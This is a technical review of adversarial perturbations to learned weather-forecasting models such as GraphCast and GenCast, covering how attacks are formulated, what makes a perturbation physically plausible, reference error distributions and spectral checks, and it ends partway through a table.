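# Physical plausibility and spectra of adversarial perturbations to learned weather models

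## Starting states, perturbations and the meaning of "physically plausible"

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past states of the atmosphere to predict the next one. Well-known examples include GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FourCastNet from NVIDIA, and leading forecasting centres now use such models in their daily work. Each forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to that estimate, found by optimization, that makes the forecast go wrong in a way the attacker has chosen. How much the change matters in practice depends largely on whether it is physically plausible, meaning that two real states of the atmosphere, or a real state and an untampered estimate of it, could differ in that way. Physical plausibility involves several requirements, and a perturbation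 can meet some but not others.

### From an analysis to a forecast

The starting state of a forecast, which forecasters call an analysis, is a large table of numbers on a grid. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) attacked the one-degree version of GraphCast in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*. In that version, each grid point has temperature, humidity, three components of wind and geopotential (which, divided by gravity, gives the height of a pressure surface) at thirteen pressure levels, plus five surface fields such as sea-level pressure. That makes 83 values at each of some 65,000 points, or more than five million numbers.

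No observing network measures the atmosphere at all of those points. Forecasting centres therefore combine the available observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis, weighting each by its expected error. The error in the short forecast is called the background error. Centres describe it with a covariance matrix, which contains estimates of its size, how it correlates from place to place, and how errors in wind relate to errors in pressure. The resulting analysis always contains some error. Most learned models train on roughly forty years of ERA5, the record of past analyses from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They still depend on conventional, physics-based assimilation for the analyses they start from, as *HealDA* (2026) notes.

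The forecast itself is one operation, repeated. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write it as

$$x(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{NN}_\theta\big(x(t)\big),$$

where $x$ is the global state, $\theta$ stands for the network's fitted weights and $\Delta t$ is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Feeding the output back in as the next input gives a longer forecast, a rollout; with six-hour steps, ten days takes forty passes. FourCastNet starts from a single state. GraphCast takes two states six hours apart, and GenCast two states twelve hours apart, so a perturbation to either model has two parts, and any difference between the parts amounts to a false rate of change. No new observations enter during the rollout. Whatever the perturbation does to day five, it does through the network's own response.

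### Gradients and the attack problem

Every operation inside these networks has a derivative, and the software in which people build them keeps track of the operations as they run. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) puts the practical consequence plainly: one function call yields the gradient of any single output quantity with respect to any input. For a forecast quantity $J$ after $K$ steps, the chain rule gives

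$$\nabla_{x_0} J = A_0^{\top} A_1^{\top} \cdots A_{K-1}^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_K} J,$$

where $A_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of one step, taken at the $k$-th state. The computation begins at the end of the forecast and works backwards. It produces a map for every input variable, showing how much $J$ would change if one nudged each value. Physics-based models give the same kind of map through an adjoint model, a separate program that somebody has to write and maintain.

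With a learned model, anyone who holds the weights can do this. The developers of GraphCast, GenCast and FourCastNet have published their weights, and Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *FABLE* to justify assuming that an attacker knows the model completely. However, the official release of Pangu-Weather runs forecasts but does not support automatic differentiation. GenCast uses so many denoising passes for each step that Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, had to approximate its gradient.

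Nearly all the attacks solve some version of one problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F_T(x_0+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $x_0$ is the analysis, $\delta$ the perturbation and $F_T$ the rollout to lead time $T$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the forecast approaches what the attacker wants. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size. In *FABLE*, the loss is the distance to chosen values at chosen places, and the limit caps the largest change at any point. The cyclone attack on GraphCast steers a storm's track and lets input values change by up to three standard deviations, which is very permissive. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) first set no limit and push a 24-hour FourCastNet forecast towards the weather of hour 120. They then restrict the variables,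 the region and the roughness of the perturbation.

The formula also has uses other than attacks, and these provide as much evidence about realism as attacks do. If the loss is the error of the forecast against later analyses, the minimizing $\delta$ is a candidate correction to the starting state. Vonich and Hakim (2026) study GraphCast this way in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) uses only the gradient of the error to find where the starting state mattered.

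Optimization makes an enormous difference to what a small change can do. To first order, a perturbation changes $J$ by the sum, over all input values, of gradient times change. In a random perturbation most of these products cancel. In one aligned with the gradient they all add up, and for $n$ input values and equal root-mean-square size the aligned perturbation has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect. With five million values the factor exceeds two thousand, though the estimate holds only while the response stays roughly linear. This is why tests with random noise are weak evidence of safety. FourCastNet's developers added Gaussian noise to its input and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed one; Arif and colleagues then moved the same model's forecast a long way with optimized changes. (An average over many noisy forecasts also hides how far the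 individual members strayed.)

### Five things that "plausible" can mean

A hypothetical perturbation helps distinguish the requirements. It adds a ripple to the height of the 500-hPa pressure surface, which lies about halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere. The ripple circles the globe between 30° and 60° north and fades out at the edges of that belt. Its crests are 5 metres high and, at 45° north, 1,000 km apart from west to east. All winds, temperatures and other levels stay unchanged.

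One test of plausibility is whether each value is within its normal range. The height of the 500-hPa surface varies from about 4,800 metres in a polar winter to about 5,900 metres in the subtropics, so a perturbation of 5 metres leaves every value ordinary. A range check catches crude tampering but little else, because a pattern can be impossible even when each value in it is ordinary.

**Is the field smooth, or suitably correlated?** The ripple easily passes this test. At 45° north, neighbouring points on a one-degree grid are about 79 km apart, and the ripple changes by at most 2.5 metres between them. By comparison, a jet stream of 50 metres per second comes with a height change of nearly 60 metres per degree of latitude.

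The ripple would also pass the more elaborate test in *FABLE*, where "realisticness" means that the altered input keeps the autocorrelations of the original. Spatial autocorrelation is measured by Moran's I (a coefficient for how alike nearby values are), and temporal autocorrelation by the correlation of each point's series with itself at a lag. The ripple would barely change the result because the test is applied to the whole field, and the ripple's variance is 12.5 square metres against tens of thousands for the height field. Deng and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that the worst-case disturbance to the autocorrelation is no larger for changes to fine-scale components than for changes to coarse ones under the same size limit. In their experiments, the setting that put most of the perturbation into fine scales had the best realism scores. An attacker can therefore raise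 the score by using finer scales, whether or not real analysis errors occur at those scales.

**Do the perturbation's scales match those of real analysis errors?** Meteorologists label horizontal scale on the sphere by the total wavenumber $l$, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 40,000 km divided by $l$. The spectrum of a field is the distribution of its variance or energy over these wavenumbers. Analysis errors have a broad spectrum, from planetary scales down to the grid. The ripple fails this test, even though it isn't noisy, because all its variance is in a band around $l = 40$.

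**Are the variables in balance with each other?** Outside the tropics, the large-scale wind nearly satisfies geostrophic balance, in which the pressure-gradient and Coriolis forces cancel. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the relation as $\mathbf{v}_g = (1/f)\,\hat{k}\times\nabla\Phi$, where $f$ is the Coriolis parameter and $\Phi$ is the geopotential. According to this relation, the ripple should come with alternating northerly and southerly winds of about 3 metres per second, but the perturbation contains none. It also violates hydrostatic balance, which relates the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature. Under a crest, the layer between 600 and 500 hPa is 5 metres thicker and should be 0.9 °C warmer, while the layer between 500 and 400 hPa is 5 metres thinner and should be 0.8 °C cooler. The balance residual is the actual value minus the predicted one, and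 here it is as large as the predicted changes themselves because the perturbation changes neither wind nor temperature.

Geostrophic balance is accurate only for weather systems and larger patterns, as *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) notes, so a similar departure from balance at a wavelength of 100 km would be only weak evidence that a perturbation is implausible. Correcting the balance also does not correct the spectrum. With the proper winds and temperatures added, the ripple would be balanced, but its spectrum would still be a spike.

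**Does the change evolve as it would in the atmosphere?** If a perturbation adds a ripple to the height field without matching winds, gravity waves would carry most of it away within hours and leave a weak remnant in balance with the existing wind. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) likewise warn in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* that unbalanced perturbations may decay rapidly in a physics-based model. If a network with a long time step turned the ripple into a displaced storm on day five, that storm would be an artifact of the network.

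A perturbation with the right scales and good balance can also fail this criterion. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared how differences between forecasts grow. In the physics-based model ICON, very small differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models they trained, differences of every size grew at about the same exponential rate.

Authors who call a perturbation realistic have often tested only the first two of these. Arif and colleagues require perturbations to obey the physical laws of weather fields, but the penalties in their loss cover maximum values and spatial roughness. No term relates wind to pressure or temperature to thickness, so the ripple would satisfy their penalties.

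### Two pictures of the same perturbation

Behind the disagreements over plausibility are two ideas of what the optimization finds.

On one view, an adversarial attack finds real meteorological sensitivities. The atmosphere is chaotic, and a small change in the right place, for instance upstream of a developing storm, can alter the weather days later. Meteorologists have used the adjoints of physics-based models to map such places for decades. Singular vectors, the starting perturbations that grow most over a set time for given norms at the start and the end, serve a similar purpose, and *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) computes perturbations of this kind for Pangu-Weather. If a network has learned how weather develops, its gradients should pick out the same structures, and an attack would then be an unlucky but possible error in the analysis.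 There is some support for this view. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the gradients of learned models as the direct analogue of adjoint sensitivities and shows the two side by side for kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay. The intermediate-decoding study found that the larger scales are close to geostrophic balance from the earliest layers of the networks' processors, which suggests that balance is part of how the networks compute a forecast and not a late correction.

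However, a model that forecasts well does not necessarily have accurate gradients. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) tests this by comparing a network's gradients with a true adjoint, using relative error and direction. Sensitivity also does not measure likelihood, because a structure may grow rapidly in the real atmosphere and still be rare among real analysis errors. Meteorologists met this problem with physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim describe work from the 1990s that sought the changes to the starting state that most reduced 48-hour forecast error. Later tests showed that different norms produced markedly different structures with comparable improvements, and that the changes often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

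The opposing view is that the optimization finds small-scale noise to which only the network responds. Training fits the network to states that resemble ERA5. An optimizer that can adjust five million values can move the input outside that set of states almost immediately, and nothing there constrains the network to behave like the atmosphere. Ueyama and colleagues state this view explicitly, writing that attacks "exploit model artifacts".

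The noise picture may fit some networks better than others. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) put white noise into the inputs of several models. Microsoft's Aurora and a spherical Fourier network removed the noise and then produced realistic fields. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields, and the noise severely disturbed GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. The noise was as large as each variable's standard deviation, far larger than any analysis error, so although the networks differed, the test is weak evidence of how they respond to perturbations of realistic size.

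Noise in a perturbation can also have little effect on the forecast. Vonich and Hakim find small-scale noise in optimized starting states and attribute it to the networks being strong denoisers. In their explanation, the first forecast step damps the noise, so it barely affects the loss and the optimization does not remove it. They add a penalty on fine-scale curvature to suppress it. Visible noise in a map of $\delta$ therefore does not show that the noise changed the forecast. Testing this would require filtering out the noise and running the forecast again.

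A perturbation can combine real knowledge of the atmosphere with artefacts of the model, and the best evidence for this comes from the same two authors. In earlier work they optimized GraphCast's starting states on 732 dates and cut its ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. The same states helped Pangu-Weather much less, with an average gain that peaked at 21% on day 4. This suggests a mixture, because changes based purely on knowledge of the atmosphere should have transferred better, and pure artefacts should not have transferred at all. In the follow-up, on 36 dates, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather, and let small adjustments to GraphCast's weights account for the rest. The state change alone then cut GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the restriction, while Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the unrestricted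 change had evidently helped only GraphCast. They caution that even a change that helps both models may not bring the starting state closer to the truth, because both learned from ERA5 and may share its faults. These perturbations were also designed to improve forecasts, and adversarial ones may mix knowledge and artefact in different proportions.

The limit on $\delta$ may also shift the proportions. In the comparison by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, learned and physics-based models behaved alike when the starting differences were large but differently when they were small. A tighter $\varepsilon$ makes a perturbation harder to spot, but it may also move it into the regime where the network's response is least like the atmosphere's. Other restrictions act on the scales directly. *FABLE* has a separate penalty weight for each band of scales, and Deng and colleagues could shift the perturbation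 from fine towards coarse scales by changing those weights. The fine-scale version stayed closer to the original input but hit its target less well.

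## Choosing the errors against which a perturbation is judged

Calling a perturbation realistic means claiming that differences of its size and shape occur reasonably often. Testing that claim requires a reference distribution, which is a set of real or modelled differences to compare the perturbation with. The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. A temperature change of 1 K is small compared with day-to-day temperature changes outside the tropics, which are several kelvin. Compared with the error of an analysis, it may be ordinary over the Southern Ocean, where observations are sparse, but very unusual over Germany, where they are dense.

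The relevant errors also depend on where the change enters. A change to the finished analysis should resemble analysis error, the difference between an untampered analysis and the true state. Background error, which the new observations have not yet reduced, is usually larger and has a different mix of scales. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Palmer, 2018) points out that observations strongly damp errors on scales larger than the spacing of the observing network and leave errors on much smaller scales unchanged. Background error is therefore too lenient a standard for large-scale changes to a finished analysis.

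### A distance that takes correlation into account

The usual measure of how far a perturbation lies from typical errors is the covariance-weighted distance, whose square is

$$d^2 = \delta^{\top} B^{-1} \delta ,$$

where $B$ is the covariance matrix of the reference errors. One can split $B$ into patterns whose errors are uncorrelated with each other (its eigenvectors). If $\delta$ contains an amount $c_i$ of pattern $i$, and errors in that pattern have variance $\lambda_i$, then $d^2 = \sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i$. A change adds little to the distance in patterns where large errors are common, and a lot in patterns where errors are nearly always small.

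Two neighbouring grid points are enough to show the effect. Suppose the error at each has variance 1 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding $a$ to both points gives a squared distance of about $1.05a^2$, while adding $a$ to one and subtracting it from the other gives $20a^2$. The changes $(a, a)$ and $(a, -a)$ have the same root-mean-square size and the same largest absolute value, so any ordinary size limit allows both or neither. But the errors at these points nearly always rise and fall together, so a change with opposite signs at the two points is far less likely to be an error.

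The example also shows that independent noise can be a very poor imitation of the errors, even when its variance is exactly right at every point. Drawing a separate random number of variance 1 for each point gives an average squared distance of 10.5, whereas real errors with covariance $B$ average 2.

For $n$ values with Gaussian errors, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2n}$. Because $d^2$ depends on both size and shape, a tiny perturbation with an implausible shape can have a small $d^2$. Dividing $d^2$ by the value it would have if all the correlations were zero isolates the shape. This ratio averages about 1 for real errors of any amplitude. It is 0.53 for $(a, a)$ and 10 for $(a, -a)$.

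A weakness of the measure is that it is dominated by the patterns with the smallest variances, which forecasters know least about. A large $d^2$ is therefore only as trustworthy as the estimates of those variances. In the example, raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.95 hardly changes $d^2$ for $(a, a)$ but doubles it to $40a^2$ for $(a, -a)$.

### Where the reference errors can come from

Independent noise is the easiest reference to generate, and people who work with learned models often use it. Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, added it to the starting states of Pangu-Weather to produce ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. FourCastNet's developers had scaled such noise to 0.3 of each variable's standard deviation. Bülte and colleagues got better results with 0.001, which is 300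 times smaller. However, an amplitude that gives good forecasts need not match the size of real analysis errors.

Meteorologists have known for decades that physics-based models respond oddly to this kind of noise. Palmer recalls an experiment in which Tony Hollingsworth, a former head of research at ECMWF, added uncorrelated noise to a model's starting state. Hollingsworth expected the noise to grow, but the model's diffusion terms damped it exponentially.

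Smoother noise is an improvement because it gives neighbouring points similar changes. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) draws a random field on the sphere with a Matérn covariance, a standard formula for how correlation falls with distance, then multiplies it by a scale factor and by the variable's climatological standard deviation. The changes are therefore largest where the weather varies most, which need not be where the analysis is most uncertain. The formula also doesn't link the change in wind to the change in pressure. Bülte and colleagues also tried Perlin noise, which gets its smoothness by interpolating between random values on a lattice, and found that it made a negligible difference to their forecast scores, so these scores are evidently a poor test of whether a perturbation has realistic correlations.

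A forecasting centre's background-error covariance links errors in different variables. But a full matrix for five million values would have 25 trillion entries, so centres build it from simpler pieces, including assumptions about balance and how correlation falls with distance. A distance computed from this matrix partly measures agreement with those assumptions. For a finished analysis, one would also want the analysis-error covariance, which Palmer calls the natural measure for starting perturbations in studies of predictability. He cites several comparisons from the late 1990s in which a simple energy norm approximated it well. Those comparisons concerned singular vectors of physics-based models, though, and do not establish that every perturbation with small energy is a likely error.

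Ensembles provide samples of the errors instead of a covariance matrix. According to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), ECMWF repeats its data assimilation with perturbed observations, model and boundary conditions, then subtracts the mean of the resulting analyses from each one. It adds these differences to its best analysis to start 50 perturbed forecasts. The differences inherit correlations and cross-variable links from the assimilation and change with the weather, so they are a good reference for a particular date.

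But the 50 starting states also contain singular vectors, which ECMWF adds because they grow fast. Palmer shows that the ensemble would spread too little without them. Judging an attack against the complete starting states is therefore partly circular, because the singular vectors were themselves optimized for growth. The assimilation differences alone avoid that problem but probably understate the size of real errors. A sensible procedure is to judge the attack's shape against the assimilation differences and allow a somewhat larger amplitude.

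A small ensemble is not enough to compute $B^{-1}$ directly. Fifty samples describe at most 49 independent patterns out of five million, and anything outside those patterns would have infinite distance. It is safer to calculate one statistic at a time, such as the variance in a band of scales, for the perturbation and for many ensemble differences, and then see where the perturbation falls among the differences. The difference between two members with independent errors has twice the variance of either error, so the comparison must account for this.

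Another sampling method takes two unrelated past states and scales down their difference. Bülte and colleagues draw both from the same month in different years, following earlier work on physics-based ensembles. Any linear balance that holds for both states also holds for their difference, so wind and pressure stay consistent and the difference is a good reference for balance. It is a bad reference for the spectrum because its variance, like that of the weather itself, is concentrated in very large patterns.

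Finally, one can subtract the analyses of two forecasting centres for the same moment. Both are untampered estimates, and a learned model could plausibly start from either, so there is good reason to think that a perturbation resembling their difference is possible. However, subtraction removes any error the two analyses share. If their errors have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the errors are likely to be correlated because centres use many of the same satellites. The difference also includes lasting disagreements between the centres' models, for instance over mountains that they represent at different resolutions. These should be removed first by subtracting the average difference.

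None of these references is sufficient alone. Assimilation differences are the best starting point for a perturbation to the analysis, and differences between centres provide a check that does not depend on one centre's assumptions. Independent noise is useful mainly as a control.

### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues describe their perturbations as "statistically indistinguishable from natural noise", which is an unusually strong claim. They attacked GenCast, a model that Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, reported was more skilful than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast produces each forecast by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. This randomness complicates an attack, because a perturbation that works with one draw of the noise may fail with another. Imgrund and colleagues approximated each forecast step with two denoising passes,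 one from the higher half of the noise levels and one from the lower half, and drew new levels in each of 50 rounds of optimization.

The experiments ran GenCast on a one-degree grid with ERA5 data from 2022. The targets were 100 urban centres drawn at random from the world's 1,000 most populous, each paired with a random date. The attacks changed the two input states two days before that date to try to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there. Success was measured using the median of five forecasts.

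The perturbation of each variable had to average zero over the grid, and its standard deviation could not exceed $\varepsilon$. After every step, the attack enforced this with

$$\Pi_\varepsilon(\delta) = (\delta - \mu_v)\,\frac{\min(\varepsilon, \sigma_v)}{\sigma_v},$$

where $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the perturbation's mean and standard deviation for variable $v$. This is a limit on the global spread and not on any single value. A perturbation confined to 100 of a field's 65,160 grid points could be about 25 times $\varepsilon$ at each of them and still comply.

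The paper derives its largest budget from a scenario in which the attacker controls one satellite. About 100 satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation, so the paper attributes roughly 1% of the total observation error to each. It uses background error as a cautious substitute for observation error, which is usually larger, and sets the maximum at 0.25%. To estimate background error, it runs GenCast one step ahead, subtracts the ERA5 analysis for that time, and averages the variance over the whole globe, so Germany and the Southern Ocean get the same allowance. A single GenCast forecast also includes the model's random variation, which makes the estimated error larger than that of an ensemble average.

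At the full budget, the attacks raised the forecast wind by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm on average. An event counted as extreme if it reached the 99th percentile of yearly maximum departures from normal. Reaching that level took only about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain, though targets far from the equator needed somewhat more. Replacing the two-pass approximation with a single pass left the wind attack with only 59% of its effect and the rain attack with 34%.

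They also used the full budget to conceal three real events in forecasts made two and a half days ahead. The altered forecasts removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans. For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack cooled the forecast too much, producing July temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

The abstract describes the change as less than 0.1% "of the measurements". This percentage refers to the amount of noise, but it is easy to misread as the share of input values changed. The attack may alter all five million input values.

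### What the detection test measures

To find out whether a defender could notice, Imgrund and colleagues model the analysis as the true state plus independent Gaussian noise. Background error contributes variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the attack adds $\varepsilon^2$, which gives

$$\bar{x} = x + \mathcal{N}(0,\; \sigma_b^2 + \varepsilon^2).$$

A chi-square test then checks whether the total variance is larger than it should be, assuming that the defender knows the normal variance exactly and that it never changes. At the smallest budget at which each attack produces an extreme event, the average probability of detection was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. The probability was at least 99.9% on all three for AdvDM, an older attack on diffusion models that needs much more noise to have the same effect.

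This test adds up squared errors, so their arrangement doesn't affect the result. The changes $(a, a)$ and $(a, -a)$ give identical results. A perturbation made entirely of ripples at one wavelength, or one with a pressure change and no matching wind, would also give the same result as any other perturbation with the same variance. "Indistinguishable from natural noise" therefore means only that the total variance is hard to distinguish from normal. The model of natural noise also has no correlation between neighbouring points or between variables, and real analyses do not contain noise of that kind.

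Ueyama and colleagues give some evidence that the perturbations have a distinctive structure. They reran the attack to suppress 219 extreme rainfall events, changing only wind and temperature in one of the two input states. The changes were largest in the upper atmosphere, which they consider unrealistic because heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle troposphere. This is a reasonable objection to a proposed weather intervention, which was their subject. It is weaker as evidence about analysis error, which should be judged by where analyses tend to be wrong, and wind errors are often largest near the jet stream. Settling the matter would require comparing the vertical profile of the attack with that of assimilation differences.

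### Two readings of 0.25%

How small the perturbations are depends on what the budget refers to, and the conference version of the paper does not settle it. The authors limit "the increase in noise" to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as the perturbation's standard deviation, and the section on concealed storms gives $\varepsilon \le 0.25\%$, this could mean that $\delta$ has a spread of 0.25% of the background error. But the graphs label their axes as an increase in noise, from 0% to +0.25%. On that reading the total spread rises by 0.25%, and because variances add,

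$$\varepsilon = \sigma_b\sqrt{1.0025^2 - 1} \approx 0.071\,\sigma_b .$$

The perturbation would then be 28 times larger. With $n$ = 5 million independent values, the measured variance has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, or about 0.063%.

| | Spread of δ is 0.25% of background error | Total spread rises by 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of δ if background error is 1 K | 0.0025 K | 0.07 K |
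| Increase in total variance | 0.0006% | 0.50% |
| Shift of the test result, in standard deviations | 0.01 | 7.9 |
| The same shift at a budget of 0.08% | 0.001 | 2.5 |

The published detection rates fit the larger perturbation much better. If $\delta$ had only 0.25% of the background-error spread, the test would flag attacks about as often as untouched data, and the rates for wind and rain would be nearly equal, but they differ by a factor of 15. DP-Attacker, an earlier attack, reached the temperature threshold on average with a budget below 0.25%, yet the test detected it 46% of the time. Such differences are easy to explain if the total spread rises by the stated percentage. The paper does not report the test's threshold, but one at about 4.4 standard deviations would catch roughly 3% of attacks at a budget of 0.08% and 0.2% at a budget of 0.05%. Ueyama and colleagues also set the limit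 at 0.07 "in normalized units", following the original code. They do not define the unit, but the number matches if the unit is the background-error spread.

The most dramatic forecasts and the lowest detection rates come from different perturbations. The detection rates of 3% or less are for attacks that barely reach the extreme threshold. The attacks that produced the hurricane-force winds and concealed the three events used the full budget, which on the larger reading shifts the test result by nearly eight standard deviations. The same idealized defender would catch almost all of these attacks.

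The two readings also differ in how much a better test could achieve. Suppose the defender knows the full covariance and computes $d^2$, and the attack resembles $(a, -a)$, with a shape ratio of 10. At a budget of 0.08%, the shift on the larger reading would be about 25 standard deviations instead of 2.5, so detection would be certain. On the smaller reading, the shift would stay near 0.01 standard deviations, and the attack's unusual shape would not help the defender. Imgrund and colleagues do not report the spatial correlation of their perturbations, so the actual ratio is unknown.

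Real correlations between errors would make the variance test even less effective than the paper's calculation suggests. If they leave only one independent value in every hundred, the standard deviation of the measured variance grows tenfold, and even the full-budget attack shifts the variance by less than one standard deviation. But correlation also gives a test that uses the covariance more information for detecting an attack. The paper's result is therefore good evidence against testing total variance, but little evidence against testing with the covariance.

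### The reply about defenders and observations

Imgrund and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their test is too simple. They reply that it assumes a "far stronger defender" than any real quality control, which uses hand-made rules to check whether observations agree with their neighbours and with the expected value. They are right about the variance. No centre knows its error variance to within half a percent, the variance changes with the weather, and a defender would need the true state to measure the errors. But the existing rules do compare neighbouring observations, if crudely, and the chi-square test does not, so a defender who knows the variance exactly can still miss a pattern that one who knows less would notice.

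They concede part of this. Their attack does not impose strict physical dependencies between variables, and they accept that a check for physical inconsistencies might detect it. They add that untampered analyses also violate physical constraints slightly because of measurement errors, and that a general anomaly detector might flag any extreme weather. Both cautions are fair, and both support using a reference distribution, since a defender has to know how large the violations in untampered analyses usually are.

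The other objection is that the attack changes the grid, while someone who controls a satellite can only change observations. The authors answer that they considered the practical situation across all grid points, that the attacker only adds noise, and that the limit on the noise is conservative. This covers the size of the perturbation, but data assimilation also restricts its shape. In the simplest linear form, a change $\delta_y$ to the observations alters the analysis by

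$$\delta = B H^{\top}\left(H B H^{\top} + R\right)^{-1} \delta_y ,$$

where $H$ converts grid values into the quantities observed and $R$ is the covariance of the observation errors. Everything the attacker does passes through $B$ and takes on its correlations.

In the two-point example, suppose an instrument observes both points with an error variance of 1. To change the analysis by $(a, a)$, the attacker must falsify each reading by about $1.5a$. A change of $(a, -a)$ requires falsifying each reading by $11a$, which a check on individual readings is more likely to catch. Operational assimilation is more complicated, but it also tends to suppress patterns that the centre considers unlikely. Assuming that the attacker can change the grid without restriction is therefore generous to the attacker, even if the change is small.

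Two things could weaken this protection. First, forecasts are updated continuously. An attacker would have to keep up the manipulation, but false information would carry over from one analysis to the next, so smaller changes could build up. Second, researchers are developing learned systems that produce forecasts from observations without a separate assimilation step. An attacker could then compute gradients directly for the individual observations. The perturbation would be a set of false instrument readings and should be judged against the errors of those instruments, including correlations between errors from the same satellite.

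## Measuring the spectrum of a perturbation

Comparing a perturbation's spectrum with that of the reference errors shows the horizontal scales at which the perturbation is unusual. This is much easier than computing the covariance-weighted distance, because it needs one variance per scale instead of a full covariance matrix. Developers of learned weather models already use spectra to check whether their forecasts are too smooth or too noisy, and the same calculation works on a perturbation.

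### From a map to a spectrum

The calculation uses $\delta$ for one variable at one level, such as temperature at 850 hPa. For models that take two input states, such as GraphCast, spectra are worth computing for the change to each state and for the difference between the two changes.

The next step is to subtract the area-weighted global mean and expand the rest in spherical harmonics $Y_{lm}$, the wave patterns that play the same role on a sphere as sines and cosines on a line:

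$$\delta = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} a_{lm}\,Y_{lm}, \qquad S(l) = \frac{1}{4\pi}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} |a_{lm}|^2 .$$

Besides the total wavenumber $l$, each harmonic has a zonal wavenumber $m$, which counts the waves around a circle of latitude. A wave needs at least two grid points, so the limit $L$ depends on the grid. It is about 180 on a one-degree grid (a wavelength of 222 km) and, as *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* notes, about 720 on a quarter-degree grid. *AICON* (2026), which describes a learned model from the German weather service, follows these steps and notes that the values of $S(l)$ then add up to the variance of the field, so if the total is below the area-weighted variance on the grid, the expansion has missed part of the perturbation.

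Finally, one computes the average spectrum of many reference differences in the same way and divides:

$$R(l) = \frac{S_\delta(l)}{S_{\text{ref}}(l)} .$$

To compare shapes regardless of size, one first scales both spectra to add up to 1.

Conventions differ between papers. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) divides each sum by $2l+1$, the number of harmonics at that wavenumber, but this factor cancels in $R(l)$. The paper also gives wavelength in degrees as $180/l$, which is half the full wavelength.

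*Community Research Earth Digital Intelligence Twin (CREDIT)* (2024) groups the variance by $m$ instead of $l$. This can hide fine structure, because stripes parallel to the equator have $m = 0$ however thin they are. The 1,000-km ripple from the earlier example has $l$ near 40 but $m$ of only 28, because a circle of latitude at 45° is shorter than the equator. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) shows both a global spectrum and one along the 60° N circle, which is half as long as the equator. For a perturbation, the global spectrum by $l$ is safer.

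A single perturbation also gives a noisy estimate of the spectrum at large scales, where there are few harmonics. If the coefficients are independent and Gaussian, $S(l)$ scatters around its expected value with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(2l+1)}$. This is 53% at $l = 3$ and 10% at $l = 100$, so a twofold excess is weak evidence of a real difference at $l = 3$ but strong evidence at $l = 100$.

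### Why the ratio matters more than the raw spectrum

Consider a perturbation that is white on the sphere, meaning that every harmonic has the same expected variance, and cut it off at $l = 180$. There are $(l+1)^2$ harmonics up to and including wavenumber $l$, so the share of variance above $l = 60$ is

$$1 - \frac{61^2}{181^2} \approx 0.89 .$$

About 89% of the variance is at wavelengths below about 670 km, even though no single harmonic stands out.

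Errors in analyses and short forecasts are correlated between neighbouring places, so much less of their variance is at fine scales. As an illustration, suppose the reference spectrum is

$$S_{\text{ref}}(l) \propto \frac{2l+1}{\left[1 + l(l+1)/400\right]^2},$$

which corresponds to correlations that fade over a few hundred kilometres. The formula is a made-up example and not an estimate from a forecasting centre. A real comparison should use the centre's own statistics for the variable and level in question.

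| Total wavenumber | Wavelength | White perturbation | Illustrative reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | over 2,000 km | 1.3% | 53% | 0.03 |
| 21–60 | 670–1,900 km | 10% | 38% | 0.3 |
| 61–120 | 330–660 km | 33% | 7% | 5 |
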